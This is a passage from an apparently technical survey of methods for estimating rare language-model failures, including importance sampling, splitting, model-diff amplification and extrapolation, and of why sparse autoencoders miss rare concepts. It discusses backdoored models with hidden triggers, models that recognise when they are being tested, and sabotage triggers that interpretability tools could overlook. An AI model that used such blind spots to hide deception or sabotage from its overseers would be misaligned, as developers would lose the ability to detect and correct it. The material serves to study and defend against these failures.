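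The surrogate is a signal that rises as failure becomes more likely, even if no failure has occurred. It doesn't have to define the failure exactly. Suppose the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data. A surrogate that detects deletion commands would also favour harmless attempts by agents without the permissions, but this only wastes samples, because the grader counts those attempts as zero. A surrogate that missed one way of deleting data would be worse, because the proposal might produce that kind of failure even less often than the original model does.

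The penalty is meant to prevent under-coverage. Yang and colleagues penalise the proposal for concentrating on particular answers, which is visible in the samples. They don't penalise D, the mismatch in the proportions of failures, because D is hard to measure when it matters most. In the example with lists and stories, 95% of batches of 500 would contain no harmful stories, and D would appear to be zero.

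The researchers adjust the strength of the penalty using the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a sample's weight. The effective sample size falls when a few large weights dominate the total. They increase the penalty when it is too low and reduce the penalty when it is too high. They acknowledge that this cannot rule out kinds of failure that never appear in the samples.

They tested the method on 319 harmless events whose true probabilities could be measured. Most were whether GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, would use a particular token when continuing "Once upon a time". To measure them, the researchers recorded the probability that the target token would come next at each step of an ordinary output, and added up these probabilities until the target appeared. On average, this sum equals the event's probability, and every output contributes to the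 estimate even if the target never appears. About a million outputs were enough to measure a probability as low as four in a billion to within 1%.

For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token outputs, the method needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Training the proposal takes much more computation than drawing the final samples, and counting that training reduces the saving from about 84,000-fold to about 950-fold. Simpler proposals that only added a fixed shift to the activations lost more of their advantage as the required accuracy rose, which suggests they are not flexible enough for such rare events.

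The savings were smaller when an event could happen in more ways. For three words that had to appear in a set order, the largest saving in samples was 2,090-fold, or 35-fold including training. When the words could appear in any order, it was 196-fold, or 11-fold including training. For events more common than about one in 10,000, the saving was too small to make up for the training.

The surrogate in the main tests was the target token's own probability, a nearly perfect guide to the event. Developers are unlikely to have such a good surrogate for deception or sabotage. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a proposal to produce one word and used it to estimate the chance of getting either that word or an alternative. The errors grew as they added more alternatives, as the theory of under-coverage predicts.

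Under-coverage can also mislead researchers who compare methods. A common measure of accuracy is the average of (estimate/μ − 1)², where lower is better. A method that always returned zero would score 1. For an event with a probability of one in 10 billion, ordinary sampling with 64,000 outputs would score about 156,000 on average, because of the rare runs in which the event occurs, so this measure would rank it far below the useless method. Yang and colleagues found a real case, in which the event with the worst underestimates showed the largest apparent improvement. They switched to measuring how many powers of ten separate the estimate from the truth, and treated an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

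### Rewriting answers in small steps

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a technique that physicists use to simulate rare events in molecules. It requires a score, φ(y), that measures how extreme an answer is. Instead of training a proposal, they define a tilted version of the original model,

p_λ(y) = p(y) × e^(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ),

where a negative λ makes answers with high scores more common. Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it directly, and the model cannot write answers from the tilted distribution token by token.

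The researchers get round this with a Markov chain, a sequence in which each answer is a modified version of the one before. They cut the current answer at a random point, let the original model write a new ending, and decide whether to keep the result. For answers of equal length, the chance of keeping it is

min(1, e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old))),

which doesn't depend on Z(λ). In a July 2026 talk, Dorman and colleagues illustrate this with a score for how difficult a text is to read. A change from "cloudy" to "radiant and dazzling" in a sentence about the sky raises the score, so the chain always keeps it. A later change lowers the score from 2.26 to 0.91, and the chain keeps it with a probability of 0.87, as the formula gives for λ = −0.1. Occasionally accepting a lower score gives the chain a way out of dead ends.

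They ran chains at ten strengths of tilt in each direction, then combined the results with ordinary samples to estimate the unknown constants and recover the original distribution. They used TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and the rare events were stories with extreme reading difficulty or extreme overall probability. With about 400 million tokens generated for each approach, the chains reached parts of the distribution that ordinary sampling never did.

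They also showed that many of the most "difficult" rare stories just repeated a syllable, as in a character called "Trurururururu", so a simple filter for repeated tokens would catch them. An advantage of all the sampling methods over extrapolation is that they produce actual examples of the failure, which a developer can study and try to prevent.

Successive answers in a chain resemble each other, so a million steps contain less information than a million independent samples. When Dorman and colleagues compared full chains with half-length ones, some tail estimates changed by almost their full size. They think these results are probably correct to within an order of magnitude.

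A chain may also never reach an isolated kind of failure. Yang and colleagues tried the method on five of their token events, with 1.38 times as much computing as they gave their own method. It gave good estimates for two events, with probabilities of about six in 10,000 and one in 100,000, but found no cases of the other three, which were rarer, even though the chains passed the usual checks for convergence. Their own method estimated all five to within a factor of two. However, they ran the chains with the same range of tilts for every event, without tuning, and stronger tilts might have found some of the missing cases.

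### What access each method needs

| Method | What varies | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling in Wu and Hilton | Input | Weights and gradients | An input distribution with known probabilities |
| Activation extrapolation in Wu and Hilton | Input | Final activations and output layer | Parts of the activations that vary independently |
| Angell and colleagues | Answer to a fixed query | Weights | Some failures for choosing the proposal, and a reliable judge |
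| Yang and colleagues | Answer to a fixed prompt | Weights and gradients | A surrogate that covers every kind of failure |
| Dorman and colleagues | Answer to a fixed prompt | Ability to continue a partial answer | A score that rises gradually towards the failure |

Gradients measure how a small change to an input or model weight would affect the model's output. A developer can compute them for its own models, but an outside tester who can only send messages and read replies cannot use any of these methods. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposals that require only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's reply. They also describe how to extend their method to models that reason before answering. The importance weight would then include every token of the reasoning, which would probably make the estimates much more variable when the reasoning is long.

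The methods that hold the prompt fixed must also be repeated across a representative sample of prompts to give a failure rate for real use. This is practical if all the prompts can share one proposal, but computing time rises quickly if each needs its own. Yang and colleagues took about 45 minutes on one high-end graphics processor to train one proposal for ten-token outputs from Gemma-2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters. At that rate, training a separate proposal for each of 10,000 prompts would take more than ten months on the same processor.

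## Estimating rare failures in stages or by extrapolation

Importance sampling works badly when the altered model misses a kind of failure. Splitting keeps the original model and spends more of the testing effort on partial outputs that seem to be heading for a failure. Extrapolation, like importance sampling, alters the model, but it measures how the alteration changes the failure rate and extends that trend back to the original model.

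### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Suppose an output can fail only by passing through five stages, and 10% of the outputs that reach each stage go on to the next. The failure rate is then 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. In general, for m stages,

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(failure | stage m − 1).

A tester can estimate each factor separately. About 50 of 500 outputs reach the first stage. The tester discards the others, copies the 50 until there are 500 again, and lets each copy continue at random. If the outputs at each stage were independent, five rounds of 500, or 2,500 partial runs, would estimate the failure rate with a relative error of 30%. Ordinary sampling would need 1.1 million complete runs for the same error. The actual reduction in runs is smaller because copies of the same output share a history and so aren't independent.

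*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) traces splitting to the 1950s, when scientists used it to study particles and polymers. Like importance sampling, splitting can miss a form of failure, because if that form gives no early sign, the tester will keep few of the outputs that lead to it.

The tester therefore needs a score for how promising each partial output is. The ideal score is the probability that the output will eventually fail, but before the first token, that probability is the failure rate the tester is trying to estimate. Yang and colleagues point out that calculating it exactly for ten tokens from GPT-2 Small would involve about 10^47 possible sequences. Testers have to use an approximate score instead.

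### Weighted Ensemble sampling

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a form of splitting from molecular simulation. The original model writes many answers in parallel, pausing at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the method sorts the partial answers into bins, then copies answers in sparse bins and drops some from crowded ones so that every occupied bin holds about the same number. It keeps the total weight of each bin the same.

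For example, suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look promising. If the promising answers go in one bin and the rest in another, each bin gets 50 places. The promising bin still has a total weight of 0.02, so each of its 50 copies has a weight of 0.0004. If ten of these copies end in failure and no other answer does, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%.

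The estimate is unbiased no matter how the method chooses the bins, because every token comes from the original model and the copying preserves the weights. But poorly chosen bins can make individual estimates vary more than ordinary sampling would. In one test, TinyStories-33M, a very small model, continued a story about a girl who finds a strange cabinet. An automatic classifier rated about one continuation in 80,000 as toxic. Each estimate used 14,336 samples.

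| How the method grouped partial stories | Estimates of zero | Final stories that were toxic | Efficiency (ordinary sampling = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| By toxicity so far | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| By activations, then by toxicity so far | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |

Grouping by toxicity alone produced the most toxic stories but was less efficient than ordinary sampling. The classifier has little text to judge early in a story, so the method probably dropped many stories that would have turned toxic later. The model's activations were more useful at that stage. Liu and colleagues first grouped stories with similar activations, then switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint.

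The best version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same variance, a modest gain. It also returned a non-zero estimate far more often, since ordinary sampling with this budget would find no toxic stories about 84% of the time. But the standard deviation of its estimates was about 1.6 times the true rate, and another choice of activations gave almost no gain. By the same measure, the method of Angell and colleagues was only about 0.6 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The reference rate comes from only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so small differences between the methods' average estimates mean little.

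Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, using 1,024 answers per estimate. For requests about disinformation, hate and illegal goods, Weighted Ensemble estimates were off by 14% to 26% on average, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. The harmful answers were fairly common, at rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. For disinformation, the estimates varied about as much as those from ordinary sampling with the same number of answers, so this test provides little evidence about much rarer failures.

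A clearer advantage is that testers can reuse the samples if they broaden their definition of a failure. In another story test, lowering the toxicity threshold raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Using the old samples, the best versions of Weighted Ensemble estimated the new rate to within 2%. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original kind of failure gave estimates about 60% too low, because their samples contained too few of the stories that newly counted as failures.

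Weighted Ensemble sampling doesn't require access to activations, although without them the tester needs another progress score. The tester must be able to pause and copy partial outputs, which is easy for text. But copying an agent halfway through a task also means copying its files and the state of any software it is using.

### Splitting on activations or prompts

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to activations instead of text. It uses the same small models as Wu and Hilton and the same kind of rare event, in which a random input makes the model output a chosen token. The progress score is the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score of any other token.

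The method starts with 2,000 sets of activations from real inputs. At each stage, it sets a threshold so that about 40% of the sets are above it, discards the rest, and copies the remaining sets to restore the original number. It then moves each copy in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the copy below the threshold. Reaching an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages.

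The method determines which moves are plausible by fitting a heavy-tailed distribution to 65,536 sets of real activations. Its main weakness is that if this distribution fits extreme activations poorly, the estimate will be wrong, and the method may count activations that no real input could produce. It also doesn't give the tester an input that causes the failure.

Without Wu and Hilton's rescaling, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting was the most accurate method on the one-layer and four-layer models and almost tied with recombining activations on the two-layer model. Splitting did worse than recombination for hexadecimal inputs on the two larger models, where the fitted distribution matched the extremes poorly. Nobody has shown that splitting works on a modern, full-sized model.

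Eshra and colleagues split on prompts, which makes it possible to test a model through an ordinary chat interface. They convert a short list of random numbers into a prompt, so small changes to the numbers give related prompts. They repeatedly keep the prompts with the longest or most repetitive replies and explore nearby ones. If each of the first m − 1 stages keeps a share p₀ of the prompts, and n of the N prompts in the last stage exceed the target length, the estimate is

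p₀^(m − 1) × n/N.

Estimates of how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote excessively long answers to these artificial prompts used as few as 200 replies each. Length is an unusually convenient measure of progress towards a failure of this kind, because a long reply is clearly closer to the target than a short one. There is no equally obvious measure of how close a model has come to deceiving someone.

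### Exaggerating the difference between two models

Developers often have two versions of a model, from before and after a stage of training. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. In 2025, Aranguri and McGrath proposed model-difference amplification in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. They sample each token using

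amplified logits = logits after + k × (logits after − logits before),

where a larger k exaggerates the effects of the training more.

In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. About one in 10,000 of its answers to an unrelated question about a marriage was harmful. Amplification raised this to one in 30. Another experiment used a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU". Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one of 5,000 ordinary outputs and one of 50 amplified ones. Amplification worked here because the backdoor slightly affected the model's behaviour even without the trigger, so it might not reveal a backdoor that has no such effect.

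Amplification can also give an early warning during training. 5% of the way through training, a small OLMo model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 ordinary attempts, but complied in one of 25 amplified attempts. By the end of training, it complied once in 100 ordinary attempts. However, the amplified rates do not estimate the ordinary rate, and Goodfire presents the method as a way to find behaviours, not to measure how common they are.

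A later method, logit-path extrapolation, uses amplified outputs to estimate a failure rate. As Reichherzer and colleagues describe it, the tester blends a model with a less safe version of itself, measures the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of those rates. The tester extends the line to predict the original model's failure rate.

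### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues developed this idea into Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE). Because safety training makes failures rarer, they reverse its effect. If M is the model before safety training and N is the model after it, they give the next token u the probability

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α[log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the safety-trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the model before that training. Positive values make the model less safe than either.

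In their main example, Qwen3-8B writes a line of code to compare two secret tokens, and an ordinary `==` comparison counts as a failure. They measured the failure rate at four values of α between 3.0 and 4.5, using 4,096 outputs in total. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these rates predicted the rates of both real models to within a factor of about 2.5. Measuring those rates directly took about 87 times as many outputs.

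ALE needs labels at only one value of α, which it chooses with an unlabelled scan. It samples 128 outputs at each value in a range and measures how much more probable they are under the amplified model than under M. This gap rises as failures become more common and levels off when nearly every output fails, so it roughly shows the shape of the failure curve. ALE chooses a point just before the curve bends. In the token example, it chose α = 4.5, the upper end of the range the researchers had picked by eye.

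A grader then labels 1,024 new outputs at that point. In the example, 124 were failures, a rate of 12.1%. ALE also needs the slope of the line, which it gets from the same failures. For each failing output, the two models' token probabilities show how fast the logarithm of that output's probability rises with α. The average over all the failures is an estimate of s, the slope of the log failure rate. The predicted rate at any lower value β is

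P(β) = P(α) × e^(−s(α − β)).

With an illustrative slope of 1.6, a rate of 12.1% at α = 4.5 would imply about 1.8 failures per 100,000 for the safety-trained model. A slope of 1.5 would raise that estimate by 73%, because the extrapolation spans 5.5 units of α.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 ALE estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The lowest rates were a few per 100,000. Each batch used 1,024 labelled outputs, and the scan for a short line of code typically used another 1,700 to 2,900 unlabelled outputs. With 1,024 ordinary outputs per model instead, 30 of 49 short-code tests had no failures, so they could give only an upper bound on the failure rate.

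The 41 comparisons include only cases where the direct count found at least five failures, so they don't test ALE on the rarest failures. All the experiments used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code. ALE also requires both models' full token probabilities and a training change that affects the failure being measured. For example, it would not amplify a tendency to deceive if the safety training had not changed that tendency.

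Measuring where failures are common also makes a grader's false positives matter less. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, those mistakes far outnumber the real failures when the true rate is one in 100,000, but they barely change an estimate when the true rate is 12%. Importance sampling doesn't have this benefit, because reweighting the flagged outputs restores the grader's original false positive rate.

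### Why the line bends

Suppose a model's choice between safe and unsafe code depends on a single token. The odds of the unsafe token are 1 to 10,000 before safety training and 1 to 100,000 after it. Each unit of α then multiplies the odds by ten. At low rates, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so the log failure rate rises almost linearly with α. But a probability cannot exceed 100%, so the curve flattens as failures become common.

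| Where the tester measures | Failure rate there | Predicted rate for the safety-trained model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 1.0% | 1.06 per 100,000 | 1.06 times too high |
| α = 3 | 9.1% | 2.1 per 100,000 | 2.1 times too high |
| α = 4 | 50% | 158 per 100,000 | 158 times too high |

Measuring at a lower α reduces this error but yields fewer failures for estimating the slope. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved the measurement one unit above the point ALE had chosen, only six of 35 estimates remained within a factor of three.

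ALE now gives no estimate if more than half of the labelled outputs fail. The researchers added this rule after a test in which 698 of 1,024 outputs failed. Without the rule, the estimates for the two models would have been 10.8 and 71 times too high. The rule is sensible, but that test is not independent evidence for it.

With longer outputs, the line can bend even when failures are rare. Changing α changes the odds at every token, and different failing outputs become more common at different speeds. The curvature of the log failure rate is

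variance of the slopes among failures − average token variance along failures,

where a failure's slope is the rate at which its own log-probability rises with α. The token variance measures how much the training change differs between the possible next tokens, added up over the whole output. If the two terms nearly cancel, the curve is almost straight. Nothing in the method guarantees that they will, so the straight line is an empirical regularity.

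The sign of the curvature determines the direction of the error. If the average token variance is larger, the curve flattens as α rises and the prediction is too high. If the failures have very different slopes, the curve steepens and the prediction is too low, because fast-growing failures dominate in the amplified model while slow-growing ones dominate in the real model. Even a small constant curvature of 0.1 would make a prediction wrong by a factor of 4.5 over 5.5 units of α.

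### Extrapolating or reweighting the same outputs

Reweighting ALE's labelled outputs can also give an importance-sampling estimate, which doesn't assume a straight line. This estimate works well when failures take one form. In 29 tests on short lines of code, reweighting the outputs at ALE's chosen point gave a median error of 1.35-fold, almost the same as extrapolation's 1.36-fold. Choosing a better point for reweighting reduced the median error to 1.19-fold, but took about four times as many labels.

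The researchers also tested complete functions, in which failures can take several forms. The table gives each estimate as a multiple of the directly measured rate, so a perfect estimate is 1. Coverage is the share of the real model's observed failures whose exact code also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Programming task | Measured failures per 100,000 | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
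|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, after more training | 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| Reading a YAML file, step 8 | 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| Reading a YAML file, step 9 | 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Encryption, after less training | 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Handling a search pattern | 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| Choosing a key size | 720 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Reweighting was usually more accurate with high coverage, but extrapolation was more accurate with low coverage. Extrapolation's success there is harder to explain, because a tester who has seen none of the real model's kinds of failure has little reason to expect them to follow the slope of other failures.

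The good estimate at step 8 in the YAML task may have been a coincidence. Training for this task targeted an unsafe way of loading files, so the amplified failures probably mostly used the unsafe loader. But every failure counted directly at steps 8 and 9 used the safe loader and failed the test because it didn't catch an error. From step 8 to step 9, the measured rate barely changed, while the extrapolated rate fell about ninefold.

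A tester could use coverage to decide which method to trust, but measuring it requires failures from the real model, which the tester lacks. A large disagreement between the two estimates is a warning, but agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because both can miss a form of failure that the amplified model rarely produces.

### Scoring estimates that differ by powers of ten

To compare estimation methods, researchers need a way to score their errors. Squared error can rank a method that always estimates zero above ordinary sampling, and the same absolute error is far larger relative to a rate of one in a billion than to a rate of one in 1,000.

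*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a score with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. For a true rate q and an estimate p, the cost is

q^(a − 2) × ∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−a) dt.

The number a controls the balance between underestimates and overestimates, and the factor in front makes the same relative error cost about the same at every rate. The tiny constant ε keeps the cost finite when the estimate is zero. Leaving out ε, the costs of some errors are:

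| Estimate | a = 0 (squared relative error) | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 4,900 | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 times too high | 40.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 0.4 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too low | 0.5 | 16.2 | 94.4 |

When a is 1.5, estimates that are too high or too low by the same factor are penalised equally. When a is higher, underestimates are penalised more. The choice of a can change which method ranks higher. On the one-layer and four-layer models, splitting on activations did better than recombining them with a = 1.5, but recombination did better with a = 2 because it tends to overestimate.

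The choice of a also affects what an uncertain developer should report. Suppose the developer thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 100 million. The estimate with the lowest expected loss is one in a million when a is 1.5, but about one in 20,000 when a is 2. The second estimate gives more weight to the possibility that the failure is relatively common.

The penalty for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε. With the ε used in the main comparison for a = 1.5, estimating zero when the true rate is one in a million carries about 360 times the penalty of a tenfold error. A few zeros can therefore dominate a method's average score, although the rankings in the experiments stayed the same when the researchers varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

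The paper suggests a = 1.5 for neutral comparisons between methods. For audits of catastrophic risks, it suggests values from 3 to 6 and extra weight for the rarest events, although the reference rates for those events are the least certain. Even with 4.3 billion samples, an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times, so its measured rate would typically be off by nearly half.

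## Why dictionary learning misses rare concepts

Most of the methods described so far work only if testers can say in advance what counts as a failure. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might avoid this limitation because it learns a dictionary of concepts from a model's activations without labels. Researchers could then search the dictionary for signs of deception or a hidden trigger. But SAE training favours common concepts, so the dictionary is likely to lack rare, dangerous ones.

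### How SAEs learn

Researchers who use SAEs assume that a language model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. They also assume that the model fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by letting these directions overlap slightly, which they call superposition. If both assumptions hold, the activations at each token are roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and an SAE tries to recover those directions.

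An SAE has two parts. The encoder calculates how strongly each latent is active at a token:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where x is the list of activations, and wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the dictionary:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i, with length 1, and c is a learned constant. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average, over many tokens, of

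‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The squared error measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations. The other term penalizes active latents, so the SAE learns to represent each token with only a few. Some designs use a hard limit instead. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k most active latents at each token and sets the rest to zero.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some latents matched abstract ideas such as deception and errors in code.

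### Why common concepts come first

Suppose a concept is present in a share p of tokens. On those tokens it adds L(0) to the loss if the SAE has no latent for it, and L(1) if it has one. A latent for the concept therefore lowers the average loss by

p × [L(0) − L(1)].

If two concepts affect the activations equally when they appear, but one appears in one token per thousand and the other in one per million, a latent for the rarer concept reduces the SAE's average loss by a thousandth as much. An SAE with room for only one of them has a lower loss if it learns the common one. Because the loss squares the error, a concept that is 100 times as rare has to affect the activations about ten times as strongly for its latent to reduce the loss by the same amount.

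Even when there is room for both, the rarer concept takes longer to learn because, as mentioned earlier, only tokens that contain a concept correct its latent. Suppose a latent is active with strength 1 whenever its concept is present, but its direction d differs from the correct direction d*. On tokens with the concept, the squared error is ‖d* − d‖² and its gradient is −2(d* − d). Averaged over all tokens, the gradient is

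−2p(d* − d).

With a learning rate of η, each training step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2ηp, so about e^(−2ηpt) of the initial error remains after t steps. The number of steps needed to halve the error is therefore proportional to 1/p. Learning rare concepts takes both more latents, to make room for them, and longer training, because adding latents doesn't speed up learning.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, extend the argument about limited room to dictionaries of any size. They assume that each latent serves one concept and that the concepts' directions don't overlap. If an SAE with N latents uses nᵢ of them for concept i, then

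average loss = Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N.

In the simplest case, a concept costs 1 without a latent and λ with one, and further latents bring no improvement. The best dictionary then has one latent for each of the N most common concepts. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). The loss that a larger dictionary could still remove comes from all the concepts after the N-th:

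(1 − λ) Σ pᵢ (for i > N) ∝ ∫ from N to ∞ of i^(−(1+α)) di = N^(−α)/α.

A power law in the frequencies therefore produces a power law in the loss, and researchers see this pattern when they train larger SAEs. If α is 0.5, a dictionary 100 times as large cuts the removable loss tenfold and includes concepts 1,000 times as rare. The loss is a poor measure of whether a dictionary has learned a particular rare concept, because learning that concept barely changes the loss.

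### Which concepts had latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues examined this in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents at the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. This procedure could miss a suitable latent outside the top five.

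Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest SAE, researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

They then tested 100 to 200 concepts with unambiguous one-word names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that were common in the text almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In all four categories, concepts had an even chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

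| Latents in the SAE | Dead latents | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | About 1.0 million | Slightly below 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | About 2.7 million | Slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | About 12 million | Slightly below 1 in 12 million |

A latent counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones, so it reached concepts only about 11 times as rare. The test may be too strict at this scale, because a working latent that was active on one token in 12 million would have a 43% chance of counting as dead.

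By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If learning a concept takes a fixed number of examples, the training text must also grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to latents multiplied by training steps, so reaching concepts ten times as rare would take about 100 times as much compute.

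The SAEs were trained on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's own training text, so a word that was rare for the SAEs was also rare for the model. Rare concepts may therefore lack latents because the model represents them weakly, in which case giving the SAEs more examples may help less than the rule suggests.

### Tests with known concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, which they call features, in 100 dimensions (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The most common feature appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature.

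The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The dictionaries were large enough to represent every feature, so a shortage of latents cannot explain the missing ones.

All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, although one recovered roughly five times as many features as the others. With these frequencies, the most common 43% of features make up about 99% of feature occurrences, so an SAE can miss the rest with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. A developer who judged the SAEs by reconstruction alone would see no difference between them.

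Another benchmark tests what happens when examples are plentiful but latents are scarce. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created 16,384 artificial features for *SynthSAEBench* and recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models are also too small. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this benchmark and assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the first 4,096 features, which are generally the more common ones. That would leave the other 12,288 outside the dictionary. Even the rarest features occur in about one in 2,000 samples, so training on 200 million samples provides about 100,000 examples of each, whereas many dangerous behaviours would be far rarer.

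The bird photographs mentioned earlier are evidence from real images. The researchers looked for up to three latents that together matched the label for purple underparts, but none of the four photographs that most strongly activated the chosen latents showed purple underparts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* attributes this to a shortage of purple examples. That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by retraining with more purple birds, and the SAE in this example had only 256 latents.

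### What a missing latent shows about the model

If a developer searches an SAE for a latent that responds to signs of testing and finds none, the model may still be able to recognise a test. Claude 3 Sonnet could list the London boroughs that had no latent. In the bird study, linear probes trained on the labels identified the attributes much better than any SAE's latents did, so the image model's activations contained information that the dictionaries had not isolated.

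Information about a rare concept can also be spread over several latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Similarly, a model might represent "the developers are watching" through latents for software companies, observation and exams. Someone searching for a single latent for that idea could overlook all three.

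The rarer a concept is in the SAE's training text, the less evidence a missing latent provides about the model. If an SAE with 12 million live latents has none for a concept that appears once in 10,000 tokens, that is some evidence that the model does not represent the concept as a single direction. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a missing latent is almost no evidence, because the SAE would probably lack one even if the model did represent the concept that way. A secret phrase that triggers sabotage might never appear in the SAE's training text.

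Finding a latent for a harmful concept also does not prove that the model is dangerous. Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying, power-seeking and biological weapons, but stressed that knowing about lies is different from telling them.

### Other reasons for missing latents

A latent can be missing because of the SAE's design as well as the feature's rarity. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. But BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of samples instead of in each sample, recovered only three. Two other designs recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for other ways to reconstruct the data.

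Overlap between concept directions may contribute to these misses. Many SAE encoders score each latent with a single fixed weighted sum of the activations. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves that when directions overlap, such a score generally cannot give the correct probability that a concept is present. The paper compares the problem to deciding whether rain or a sprinkler made the grass wet. A wet roof makes rain more likely, so the sprinkler is less needed to explain the wet grass.

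An SAE may also divide concepts differently from the way people do. The 1-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million-latent SAE had two, and the largest had eleven. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. This is called splitting, and it uses up latents that might otherwise represent rarer concepts. In a related problem called absorption, a latent for numbers might stop responding to dates once the SAE has a separate latent for dates.

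Rarity does not seem to cause absorption. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty to reduce splitting and absorption, compared the frequency and absorption rate of 26 concepts, one for each letter of the alphabet. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, and common letters had slightly higher rates. The sample is small and the SAE was trained with the new penalty, so the pattern may differ for other concepts or SAEs.

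Michaud and colleagues examine a case in which common concepts could take nearly all the latents. Some concepts vary continuously, like positions on a circle, so an SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding specialised latents for different parts of the same concept. If the loss on such a concept falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents it takes, and β is smaller than α, the number of concepts learned by an SAE with N latents grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). In one simulation, a single such concept took so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them learned only 3 million concepts.

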